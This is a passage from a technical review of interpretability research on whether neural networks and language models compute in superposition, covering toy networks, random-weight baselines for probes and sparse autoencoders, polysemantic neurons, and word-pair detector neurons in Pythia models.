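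For the third test, they discarded the individual weights and kept only the list of codewords and three numbers: one weight for neurons in a codeword, one for neurons outside it, and an overall scale for the readout. The rebuilt network had 1.13 times the loss of the trained one. When they replaced the learned codewords with five-neuron codewords designed to overlap as little as possible, the loss was 1.12 times that of the trained network. With random codewords, it was 1.90 times. The particular codewords therefore don't seem to matter much, as long as they overlap little.

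The remaining 13% is only partly explained. The weights within a codeword vary, and making them equal harms performance. Neurons that serve more features tend to have lower weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation.

The effect of the loss is not peculiar to 50 neurons. Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks under both losses and asked how many features could be active before no weighted sum and threshold could reliably detect the hardest feature. With twice as many features as neurons, the results were:

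| Neurons | Fourth-power loss | Squared error | Untrained random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 100 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 200 | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| 400 | 10 | 1 | 8 |

The last column shows that random weights achieve most of what the fourth-power networks achieve on this measure. Random weights also come within about 2% of the lowest possible average interference. A network can therefore get close to that minimum without learning anything, although researchers have taken such closeness as a sign of efficient learned structure.

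### Which checks separated the two networks

| Check | Original network | Fourth-power network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons serve several features, and features use several neurons | Yes | Yes |
| The network responds similarly to all features | Yes | Yes |
| Loss is lower than with 50 dedicated neurons | Yes | Yes |
| The advantage exists without mixing in the target | No | Yes |
| A simple description of the weights reproduces the loss | Partly | To within 13% |

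A researcher would probably look first for the signs in the first three rows, but these appear in both networks, so they don't distinguish the two. The successful decomposition of the original network may well have described correctly which weights handled which input, but that doesn't settle whether sharing let the network compute more functions than it had neurons.

The fourth check exposed the false case by removing the linear term. If the network's low loss had come from computing 100 ReLUs efficiently, the network would have kept its advantage without that term.

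The rebuilding test is the strongest evidence for the proposed mechanism in the fourth-power network, because it builds a working network from that mechanism and measures how much the mechanism leaves out. The transplant test's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Once we know that the readout takes each feature from its own codeword, moving the activity almost has to move the answer. The test also uses one feature at a time, so it provides little evidence about interference, and it checks only which output is largest.

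These checks are much harder to run on a language model because nobody has written down the target of one of its MLP layers. Without a formula for the target, researchers can't look for a mixing term and set it to zero.

### What training finds for the AND of every pair

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs. Unlike computing 100 ReLUs, this task requires a network to combine its inputs. Hänni and colleagues had solved it with a network they designed rather than trained, using sparse random connections. In the standard setting, three inputs were active at a time, and 4,950 ANDs had to be read out from 1,000 neurons.

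Training found a different solution. Each neuron gives every input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no apparent pattern. For the phrase "social security", the neurons therefore fall into four groups, depending on the signs of their weights for the two words. With a small constant of 0.05 and no other words active, their outputs are:

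| Words present | Both weights positive (A) | Only "social" positive (B) | Only "security" positive (C) | Both negative (D) | 4 × (A − B − C + D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| "social" | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "security" | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the AND. For every pair, each neuron belongs to one of the four groups, so each neuron contributes to all 4,950 readouts. In the hand-worked example with sparse connections, a readout used only about 10 of 1,000 neurons. Other active words disturb each neuron more in the dense circuit, but the readout averages over far more neurons. Newgas estimates that the variance of the error is inversely proportional to the number of neurons in the dense circuit, but only to roughly the square root of that number in the sparse one. The dense circuit should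 therefore be more accurate when few inputs are active. The derivation relies on several approximations, but the networks did learn the dense circuit, even when they had enough neurons to give each AND its own.

Searching for small groups of cooperating neurons could miss computation in superposition, because a codeword can include every neuron in the layer.

It is less clear how much the neurons learned. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, a similar pattern of readout weights appeared, and learning the two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. Most of the information that distinguishes one AND from another is in the readout, which has separate weights for each pair. With different readout weights, the same neurons would show whether exactly one of the two words is present, instead of both. The result is close to the theorem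 about random layers, in which every AND can be read from an untrained layer.

The solution also broke down as more inputs became active. With about ten or more active inputs, some networks, especially those with few neurons, computed a weighted sum instead of an AND, outputting about 0.4 for each member of the pair that was present.

### A learned Bloom filter

*Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026) describes a third kind of trained network, whose errors are especially informative. A Bloom filter is a compact record of which items are in a set. It uses a row of switches, and each possible item has a few fixed switches, chosen at random. Adding an item turns on its switches, and an item counts as present if all of its switches are on. The filter never misses an item in the set, but it sometimes reports one that isn't there, because other items have turned on all of that item's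 switches.

The network receives a sum of a few tokens from a large vocabulary, each weighted by a random strength. It must give each of these tokens the same probability and all other tokens zero probability. The task is non-linear because the network has to ignore how strongly each token is present.

Training gave each token a codeword, visible as two separate clusters of input weights. In Gibson's account, the codeword positions are the switches, and the neurons cap their values at a common level. A function such as *x* − ReLU(*x* − 1) does this by turning both 1.3 and 2.6 into 1, so a position that three tokens turned on has the same value as one that a single token turned on. The readout for a token then adds up the values at that token's positions.

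The account predicts which mistakes the network will make, and Gibson found them. When the codewords of the tokens in the set together covered the whole codeword of an absent token, the network gave that token about the same probability as the tokens in the set. Absent tokens with a single uncovered position received much lower probabilities. These predictable mistakes are better evidence than the presence of codewords alone. The pattern of large output weights also matched the pattern of large input weights exactly. The account is still incomplete, since it does not explain why the probabilities of the correct tokens are so nearly equal.

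Contrary to the usual intuition about interference, overlap between the codewords of tokens that are present together helps here. These tokens then turn on fewer positions in total, so they are less likely to cover an absent token by accident.

### What the choice of loss means for language models

Language models train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct next token, rather than on a squared error or a fourth power. Gibson's network is the closest match among these examples, because its loss differs from cross-entropy only by an amount that training cannot change.

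Small interference can have very little effect on cross-entropy loss. Suppose the correct token scores 15 points above each of 4,000 others, before the model converts scores into probabilities. If interference raises all 4,000 wrong scores by 0.1, the loss goes up by about 0.0001. If it raises a single wrong score by 15, the loss goes up by 0.69, over 5,000 times as much. Squared error on the scores would be 40 in the first case and 225 in the second. In this situation cross-entropy behaves more like a fourth-power error, and so favours sharing. But when several tokens are plausible, small errors in their scores raise the loss roughly in proportion to the square of the error, so no single exponent describes next-token prediction.

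An MLP layer in the middle of a model is also further from the loss than the layers in these experiments. The loss doesn't score its features directly, so their errors matter only through their effect on later layers. If a later layer applies a threshold, small errors vanish and large ones flip the result, which favours sharing. If it adds up the values without a threshold, small errors still affect the result. The comment that proposed a new loss similarly suggested tasks with more discrete answers, or with several steps that each need many rough intermediate results.

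The failure under squared error and the success under the fourth power are therefore not evidence either way about computation in superposition in language models. Even in small networks, the exponent alone doesn't determine whether neurons are shared. Newgas used a root-mean-square error and still got shared neurons. However, that loss gave extra weight to the rare cases in which one or both inputs were active, and a penalty on large weights also favoured spreading the computation across neurons.

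The ReLU networks are also unrealistic because all 100 of their features are equally common and equally important, which probably matters as much. In a language model, some functions are useful in every other sentence and others once in a million tokens, so a model could reasonably give dedicated neurons to the common ones and drop many of the rare ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also leave open whether shared codewords would still emerge in a network with several layers, and whether anything like the error correction in the theory would appear with them.

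## Telling a used function from one that can merely be read

Researchers looking for a function inside a language model usually start by fitting a linear probe, a readout they train on labelled examples and test on new ones. For an AND, a successful probe is weak evidence that the model uses the function. If the probe only has to separate the cases where the AND is true from those where it is false, the sum of the inputs is enough. Even if the readout has to be close to 0 or 1, a probe can succeed on an untrained layer.

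### ANDs in a layer that has learned nothing

Hänni and colleagues' theorem about random weights concerns a layer of *d* ReLU neurons with no biases and with input weights drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. For a fixed number of active features, the readout of every pairwise AND very probably has an error of order 1/√*d*, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The readout for "social security" depends only on the signs of the weights. In about half of the neurons, the weights for the two words have the same sign, and in the rest they have opposite signs. The readout takes the average output of the first group, subtracts that of the second, and rescales the result. If the weights have a standard deviation of 1 and no other features are active, the averages are:

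| Words present | Same signs | Opposite signs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

When only "social" is present, the weight for "security" has no effect, so the two groups have the same average and their difference is zero. When both words are present, the weights add up in the first group and partly cancel in the second. The ReLU keeps strong positive inputs and sets strong negative ones to zero, so they no longer cancel in the average. The first group therefore has a higher average than the second, and dividing the difference by 0.47 gives a readout of 1. Without the ReLU, both groups would average zero in every row.

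A finite layer only approximates these averages. With *d* neurons and one word present, the typical error is about 3/√*d*, whatever the number of features. For 10,000 neurons, that is 0.03. A thousand features form about 500,000 pairs, so 10,000 random neurons make roughly 50 ANDs readable per neuron, and the worst of these readouts is off by only about 0.15.

The method needs sparse inputs. If 50 other features of equal strength are active, the typical error of this readout rises to about 1.4, which is larger than the signal. A fitted probe might do better by learning to subtract some of the noise.

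No later layer uses any of these 500,000 functions. Hänni and colleagues conclude that a successful probe may not be strong evidence that a model uses a concept, and they give the same warning about features found by sparse autoencoders. An obvious control is to run the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights, and to count only how much better the probe does on the trained model.

### XORs of unrelated features

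The XOR of two features is 1 when exactly one of them is present. It is a better test than AND because a linear probe that uses only the two features can get at most three of the four combinations right. If the combinations are equally common, a linear probe that scores above 75% must be using something else. Since the XOR is a weighted sum of the two features and their AND, accurate readouts of the features and their XOR also give the AND.

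In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) set out to disprove a suggestion that language models make such XORs readable, but the results supported it. The inputs were statements such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand" and their negations, each with "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front. Marks took the residual stream of LLaMA-2-13B at layer 14, at the final full stop, and fitted probes to 80% of the statements. On the rest, a probe could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. Probes also read the corresponding XOR almost perfectly in a second data set, in which random text ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed". A model has no obvious use for either XOR.

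Commenters who tried to reproduce this got mixed results. One, using a different model and product reviews, got above 90% accuracy for the separate features but no more than 75% for the XOR, and called the result preliminary. Another found that Pythia-70m, a very small model, exceeded 75% only in its last layer at one point in training.

Hänni and colleagues suggest that their theorem could explain the readable XORs. A control by Marks counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Marks shuffled the entries within each of LLaMA's weight matrices and could still read "Alice" and "not", but the probe for their XOR was at most 75% accurate. A commenter also passed vectors of +1s and −1s through ten random MLP layers, and could read XORs only if the input contained many copies of each feature. This fits the calculation above. Every feature in those vectors is always at full strength,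 so the inputs aren't sparse, and copying increases the share of each neuron's input that comes from the two features being XORed.

Training therefore seems to contribute something, and the discussion produced several ideas about what:

- The model may compute many other features that each correlate slightly with some combination of the two, and the probe adds them up. Marks thought this the most likely explanation, though not a satisfying one.
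- The model may represent "not" slightly differently when "Alice" is present, because the two features share neurons or attention heads. A small but systematic difference is enough for a probe.
- Early layers may compute many combinations in case later ones need them.
- Some XORs are useful. For instance, whether one of these city statements is true is the XOR of whether it contains "not" and whether the city is in the named country.

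The second idea is the most relevant here because it would make readable XORs a side effect of computing in superposition. They would then be evidence of that computation, even though the model never uses them. One commenter proposed testing this by building a network by hand to compute known functions in superposition, then probing it for XORs that its designer did not build in.

The XORs were also weaker than the features they combine. "Not" and "Alice" showed up in the first and third principal components of the activations (the directions of greatest variation), while their XOR became visible only after the fifth. This may be why probes generalise as well as they do. If a model represented truth and the XOR of truth with "Alice" equally strongly, a probe for truth trained only on "Alice" statements would rely on both signals. On "Bob" statements, the XOR signal would reverse and cancel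 the truth signal. But when Marks trained a probe on "Alice" statements, it worked well on "Bob" statements.

A random-weight baseline can therefore show that a function is readable because of training, but not that later layers use it, because training also makes some functions readable that later layers don't use.

### Feature dictionaries that score well without learned features

Probes test for functions that a researcher has thought of. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, are meant to find features without a researcher specifying them first. Counting dictionary entries as features does not show that a layer computes more functions than it has neurons, because researchers choose the size of the dictionary in advance, and its entries can look meaningful even when they reveal little about what the model learned.

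In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of three randomised versions of each model. The first version was the model before training. The second replaced all the trained weights with random ones of the same mean and variance, and the third did the same but kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input). As another control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding.

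For 100 entries from each dictionary, a language model wrote a description of the text that activated the entry. It then used the description to judge whether marks in new text showed where the entry was active. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and randomised models and close to chance for the noise control. The gap between trained and randomised models was wider in the smallest models than in the largest, so a baseline from a small model could lead researchers to overestimate the gap in a large one.

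The likely reason is that a random network still receives the same vector each time a word appears. One entry from a randomised 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each entry's activity spread across different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, but in randomised models most entries stayed tied to one or a few tokens. This measure distinguished trained models from randomised ones, which the description scores had not done, but a wide spread does not show that an entry is abstract or that the model uses it. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones.

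The second baseline keeps the trained model and restricts the dictionary instead. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, worked mainly with layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where their dictionaries had 73,728 entries for a stream of 2,304 dimensions. They gave the dictionary directions random starting values, then either fixed them there or let them move only as long as their cosine similarity with the start stayed at 0.8 or more. In another version they fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each entry. Their main comparisons were:

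| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of single entries as probes for concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row measures whether replacing some of the dictionary values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.

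These figures come mainly from the loosest restriction, which leaves more room for learning than it seems to. A direction that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point can still turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a substantial match. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6, but single entries still worked as well as probes at one of the settings. The case against using probe accuracy as a sign of real features is therefore strong, while the case against reconstruction and editing scores depends on whether one accepts the looser baseline.

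Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. An SAE could therefore miss most of the rare features, which theory suggests are best suited to sharing neurons.

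Beating both baselines would show that a dictionary reflects something the model learned. It would not show whether each entry corresponds to one feature, or whether the layer's neurons computed that feature or received it from an earlier layer. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation, so their results may not apply to transcoders.

### Polysemantic neurons in layers with room to spare

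Polysemantic neurons are the best-known sign of superposition, but they can appear without it, as in the earlier example of two perpendicular features rotated by 45 degrees.

Some computations mix their inputs in a similar way. The product of *x* and *y* equals ((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²)/4, so a layer can approximate it with two neurons that respond to the size of *x* + *y* and two that respond to the size of *x* − *y*. All four neurons depend on both inputs, so someone testing one input at a time might call them polysemantic, even though together they compute a single function.

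We can test for this kind of look-alike by changing the basis. If some rotation of the activations gives each feature its own axis, the features don't overlap. Failing to find such a rotation is weaker evidence that they do, because the search may have started from the wrong list of features. Finding one shows only how the layer stores these features. To work out how the layer computed them, we still have to look at the original neurons, because the ReLU acts on each neuron individually.

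Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that training can also produce polysemantic neurons when a network has more than enough neurons to give each feature its own. Their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains how this happens in a small network that has to reproduce its inputs. A penalty on activity pushes every weight towards zero at the same rate, while the benefit of representing a feature makes large weights grow faster than small ones. Each feature therefore ends up on a single neuron, usually the one where its random starting weight was largest.

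Two features sometimes start out with their largest weights on the same neuron. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, this should happen for about 5 of the 4,950 pairs. In about half of these cases, the weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and training pushes at least one of them off the neuron. In the other half, the weights have opposite signs and the final ReLU removes the interference, so nothing pushes the features apart. We should therefore expect two or three polysemantic neurons, even though there are 900 more neurons than features. Bringing the expected number below one would take about 2,500 neurons. The experiments matched the predicted trend.

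It is unclear how far this applies to language models. The network saw only one feature at a time. A commenter predicted that if features sometimes occurred together, polysemantic neurons would become much rarer and might disappear. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that the effect needed measuring. They also penalized activity, which is not common in practice.

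They suggest separating two such features by duplicating the neuron, adding a little noise and training further. This might work, but it would be a poor test of why the features shared a neuron, because an extra neuron would also help if the layer had too few. To show that a layer has too few neurons, we have to count both the functions and the neurons and compare the totals.

The label "polysemantic" is uncertain. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that the inputs that most strongly activate a random direction show a coherent pattern about as often as those for a trained neuron. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies words with several unrelated meanings as a confound in measures of superposition. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition rather than other causes.

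### Changing what later layers read

Only an intervention can show that a model uses a function. For "social security", one would take an input with both words and change the activations so that the readout for the AND of the two words drops from 1 to 0 while the readouts for the separate words stay the same. If later layers use the AND, the model should act as if the words no longer formed the phrase, for instance by giving "number" a lower probability as the next word. If the AND is only readable, the edit should have no such specific effect.

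Because the readouts overlap, it is difficult to edit one AND without changing others. In the random layer above, changing one AND along its own readout shifts the readout of any other AND by about 1/√*d* of the intended change. With 1,000 neurons this is only 3%, but 100 features have 4,949 other pairs, and their combined shift (the square root of the sum of squares) is about 2.2 times the intended one. A change in the model's output could therefore come from these side effects. Comparing the edit with random edits of the same size, and with edits to the ANDs of other phrases, would help to rule this out.

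The editing scores of the restricted SAEs show that an edit can succeed with dictionary directions that stay fairly close to random ones, so a successful edit does not prove that the researcher has found the model's own feature. A failed edit is also inconclusive, because a later layer may compute the AND again from the separate words.

Even a clean and specific effect would leave open whether one dedicated neuron or a group of shared ones produced the AND.

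## Word pairs detected by shared neurons in early layers

The detection of "social security" is the best-known candidate for computation in superposition in a real language model. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, reported three neurons that each respond to many unrelated phrases but together identify this one. They believed it was the first example of neurons in superposition in a full-scale language model. Three years later, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim still called the case for computation in superposition only theoretical, so they presumably did not consider this result conclusive.

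### Why models join tokens, and why sharing suits the task

"Social security" reaches a model as two tokens, and so do many single words. "Harvard" is one token after a space, but without the space it becomes "Har" and "vard". Researchers use the term "detokenization" for the step that combines such pieces into words and phrases.

Attention first has to carry information about the earlier token to the later one. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) analysed only the weights of GPT-2's first attention layer to show how the model does this. The layer favours nearby tokens, and some of its heads (units that work in parallel) also favour tokens that belong together. When the later token is "iens", two heads give their highest score to "sap", as in "sapiens". When it is "Jackson", one of these heads favours "Peter", "Jesse"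 and "Michael".

An MLP layer can then compute the AND of the two tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, and even the small fraction that are meaningful could easily outnumber a layer's neurons.

Word pairs can easily share neurons because only one pair can end at any given token. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference. In the first, a feature that is present weakly triggers the readout of an absent one, which a threshold can fix. In the second, both features are present and their signals mix, which is much harder to undo. Two word pairs never interfere in the second way. Olah (2023) notes more generally in *Distributed Representations* that *m* yes-or-no units can store only *m* features that combine freely, but exponentially many that never occur together. Retrieving features stored this second way takes a non-linear step.

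Suppose a layer has 8,192 neurons, as in Pythia-1B, each word pair has a codeword of three random neurons, and each neuron belongs to 100 codewords. The layer then covers about 270,000 pairs, 33 times its number of neurons. When "social security" appears, the activations of its three neurons add up to 3. About 300 other pairs share one of these neurons and get a sum of 1, and there is a 7% chance that at least one other pair shares two. Only one pair can end at each token, so false signals from different pairs can't combine to reach 3.

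*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) deliberately uses the same method in a lookup table of short token sequences added to a language model. Storing every possible sequence separately would take far too much memory, so several hash functions each assign a sequence to a slot that other sequences may also use. Two sequences may share a slot under one hash function but rarely do under all of them.

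Real neurons can't separate word pairs quite as cleanly as those in the illustration. Suppose one neuron fires for both "social security" and "prime factors", and each word contributes separately to its input. The crossed pairs "social factors" and "prime security" contain the same four words, so their two inputs add up to the same total as those of the real pairs. If both real pairs exceed the neuron's threshold, at least one crossed pair must exceed it too. Attention could weaken this effect by passing on less of "prime" when the current word is "security", and crossed pairs are rare in ordinary text. Still, these false signals are another reason a readout needs several neurons, and one could look for them by testing whether the neuron fires for either crossed pair.

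### Finding the neurons

Gurnee and colleagues searched for word-pair neurons with *k*-sparse probes. An ordinary linear probe can use every neuron in a layer, but a *k*-sparse probe can use at most *k*, so if it succeeds with a small *k*, a few neurons are enough to detect the feature. Testing every group of three neurons in a layer of 8,192 would require fitting 92 billion probes, so they ranked the neurons by how much their average activation differed between examples with and without the feature, and searched only among the highest-ranked.

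The study used seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons to 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons. In these models, each layer's attention and MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP layer receives information from only the current token. Neurons can therefore detect word pairs only from the second layer on, which is called layer 1 because numbering starts at zero.

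The test used 21 word pairs, such as "blood pressure", "credit card" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. For each pair, the researchers collected up to 2,000 short texts that ended with it. They added up to 4,000 texts in which a different word followed the first word, and up to 4,000 in which a different word preceded the second, so that a neuron that detected only "pressure" would not pass as a detector of "blood pressure".

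Many single neurons passed this test almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they were highly polysemantic. One neuron in the smallest model fires for both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". Anyone who looked only at those 20 examples would have mistaken it for a detector of a German word fragment.

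For "social security", Gurnee and colleagues picked three neurons from one layer. Each fires more for the phrase than for most pairs that contain only one of the words, but some unrelated text activates each neuron even more strongly. The sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. The paper gives similar examples for all 21 pairs in layers 1 to 3 of Pythia-1B.

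Three neurons are enough to detect a word pair, which is notable because in the random layer described earlier, the typical error of a readout with one word present is about 3/√*d*, or 1.7 times the signal for three neurons. The comparison is only suggestive, because choosing the best three neurons out of thousands would reduce the error, and Gurnee and colleagues did not run their probes on an untrained model. They did find that neurons detected word pairs better than random directions in the same trained layers.

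### What the result leaves open

A clean separation by a linear probe does not show that this layer computed the AND, because a plain sum of the two words in the layer's input could also provide one. The probes were applied only to the neurons, so they can't show how much the layer improved on its input. According to the appendix, the plots of individual neurons often show values from before the non-linear function. If the three-neuron sum uses those values, it is a weighted sum of the layer's normalised input, and the same separation was already available in that input.

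The study also lacks the count of functions that a conclusive case needs, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. It covers 21 word pairs, while a layer of Pythia-1B has 8,192 neurons. They consider it evident that there are more features than neurons because internet text contains so many phrases and names, but they infer this from what models must know and did not measure it.

They also did not test whether later layers use the sum. The ablations they report, which switch off a component to see what depends on it, were only on neurons other than the word-pair neurons. Setting one neuron that detects French to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model and by 0.2% in the largest. Ablating single neurons that respond to facts about people, such as their occupation, had very little effect.

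### A fingerprint in the weights

The second line of evidence comes from the weights. Gurnee and colleagues start from an idealised case in which *n* features that never occur together lie evenly spaced around a circle. One neuron per feature has to output 1 for its own feature and 0 for all the others. If the stored features and the neuron's input weights both have length α, the neuron receives α² from its own feature and α² cos(2π/*n*) from each neighbour. The bias *b* must cancel the neighbours' signal exactly and leave 1 for the neuron's own feature:

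α² = 1/(1 − cos(2π/*n*)), *b* = −α² cos(2π/*n*)

As the circle gets more crowded, the neighbours get closer, so the neuron needs larger weights to magnify the small difference between them and a more negative bias to cancel what they have in common.

| Features on the circle | Length of input weights | Bias | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | −0.45 | −0.54 |
| 10 | 2.3 | −4.2 | −9.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | −19 | −88 |

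(The paper's own formula for the product leaves out the length of the weights, but the trend is the same.)

Gurnee and colleagues calculated this product for every neuron in all seven models. The early layers stood out, with the large weights and negative biases expected from the argument. They concluded that roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers rely on superposition much more than the rest.

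However, the idealised case has as many neurons as features, with dedicated neurons that read features from overlapping storage. The fingerprint is therefore at best direct evidence of representation in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect a similar pattern when neurons are shared. They call the evidence suggestive and note that something other than superposition might explain it.

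*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the same lead author, found that only 1–5% of neurons fire on the same inputs in models trained from different random starting points. These neurons typically had large weights and strongly negative biases compared with others in their layer, yet most had one clear meaning. The most common kind responds to a single word or part of a word and appears mainly in the first two layers. The two studies don't contradict each other, because the earlier one compared layers and this one compared neurons within a layer. But the 2024 result shows the ambiguity noted earlier, since neurons that look dedicated to one feature also have large weights and strongly negative biases.

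The 2024 study also found many neurons that seemed to be duplicates, although few had nearly identical weights. One explanation it proposes is that these neurons all respond to a common feature, but each also responds to a different set of rare features. This arrangement would make a sum of three neurons informative. Another is that the neurons' errors differ and average out, which would not require sharing neurons between features.

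### Early layers with neurons to spare

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about early layers. They studied OPT models with up to 66 billion parameters. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired on over 20 million tokens of varied text. Many others responded only to a few tokens, usually variants of one word, and the largest model had 5,351 such detectors. Results were similar for sequences of two and three tokens. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers handle relatively few simple patterns and have enough neurons to give many of them their own.

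If so many neurons are idle, a shortage of neurons can't easily explain why others are polysemantic. The accidental sharing described in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* would be a more natural explanation.

However, a neuron that seems dedicated or idle might respond to many rare phrases. The search for detectors used a little over 5 million tokens, and a sample of that size would more often than not miss a phrase that occurs once in 10 million. The strange German examples above appeared only in a search of 10 billion tokens. The models also differ in architecture, and OPT models join tokens over more layers than Pythia models do, so "early layers" may have different functions in each.

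### Simpler features and repeated words

A probe that needs several neurons may have found a feature made up of simpler features. In one version of this problem that Gurnee and colleagues discuss, a probe for athletes could combine separate neurons for football players, baseball players and so on. Only one of those neurons would fire for each athlete, whereas all three "social security" neurons respond to the same phrase, so they are not this kind of combination.

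The other version is harder to rule out. A probe for living female soccer players could add the activations of three neurons, one for living people, one for women and one for soccer. All three would fire for these players, but each would also fire for many other people, so only the sum would identify the group. This would look just like the "social security" result, even though each neuron has a single meaning.

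The main argument against this reading is that the word-pair neurons respond to phrases with no apparent common property, but a common property can be hard to spot. For example, one of the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found with a probe for ice hockey players turned out to respond to Canada. A better test would be to describe each neuron's supposed property and use the description to predict which new phrases activate the neuron. If the neuron responds to an arbitrary list of phrases, these predictions should fail.

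Ambiguous words can also inflate polysemanticity scores. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* used 407 words with several meanings and compared neuron activity between pairs of sentences. In nine models with up to 70 billion parameters, neuron activity overlapped more for one word used in two senses than for two different words with the same sense. Among neurons that a standard score flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the activating pairs of inputs shared a word form, such as "bank" for a lender and for a riverside. A neuron that fires for both may simply detect the word "bank".

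The 57% applies only to inputs chosen for their ambiguity, and the paper warns against treating it as a general rate. The paper's correction for GPT-2, which it describes as conservative, reclassified about 10% of the flagged neurons. The problem hardly affects the word-pair result, because the contrasting texts repeat one of the two words, and "prime factors" and "International Coven" have no word in common. It matters more for estimates of a model's superposition that are based on the number of polysemantic neurons.

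### Causal tests of token joining

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, give better evidence that models use the result of joining tokens. They took words that normally have their own token and split them, for example "poor" into "po" and "or". They counted a split word as successfully joined if the model's activations near the end of the network resembled those for the intact word. They then copied the output of one component from a successful run into a failed one and measured how far this moved the result towards the word from the successful run.

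Comparing two kinds of word pairs separated the roles of attention and the MLP layer in Llama 2-7B. In the first kind, both words end the same way, such as "poor", which succeeds, and "error", which fails. Copying the layer 1 attention output at "or" closed 53% of the gap on average for pairs like these. In the second kind, both words begin the same way, such as "folder", which succeeds, and "food", which fails. For these pairs, copying the layer 1 attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the layer 1 MLP output closed 53%.

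Copying the MLP output also raised the share of cases in which the model's top choice for the next token matched its choice for the intact word, from 1.9% to 26.8%. Copying from an unrelated word raised it to only 2.9%. Later layers therefore depend on this MLP layer's output. The same division of labour appeared in all twelve models tested. In the three Pythia models, most of the joining was complete by layer 3, which fits the layers where Gurnee and colleagues found their neurons.

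This doesn't yet show that the neurons compute an AND. "Folder" and "food" differ in their second part, so an MLP output that carried information about that part alone could explain some of the effect. Busigin and Pinter also scaled the MLP output up and down and saw a smooth response, which they take as evidence against a discrete lookup. But the scaling happens after the neurons apply their non-linear function, so neurons that compute an AND could also produce a smooth response.

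It is also unclear how far the result extends to phrases. In Busigin and Pinter's experiments, copying the attention output between ordinary sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed only 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure. However, "the cat" doesn't need to be joined the way a split word does, and "social security" probably falls between the two cases. Most importantly for superposition, the experiments replaced the output of whole layers, which would have the same effect whether the neurons inside were shared or dedicated.

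Testing the three "social security" neurons should be fairly simple. Since only one word pair can end at a token, switching them off at "security" can't stop them from detecting their other word pairs. If the model uses these neurons, switching them off should change its predictions much more after "social security" than after "airport security". If they are shared with other phrases, switching them off where those phrases end should disrupt the model's predictions there too.

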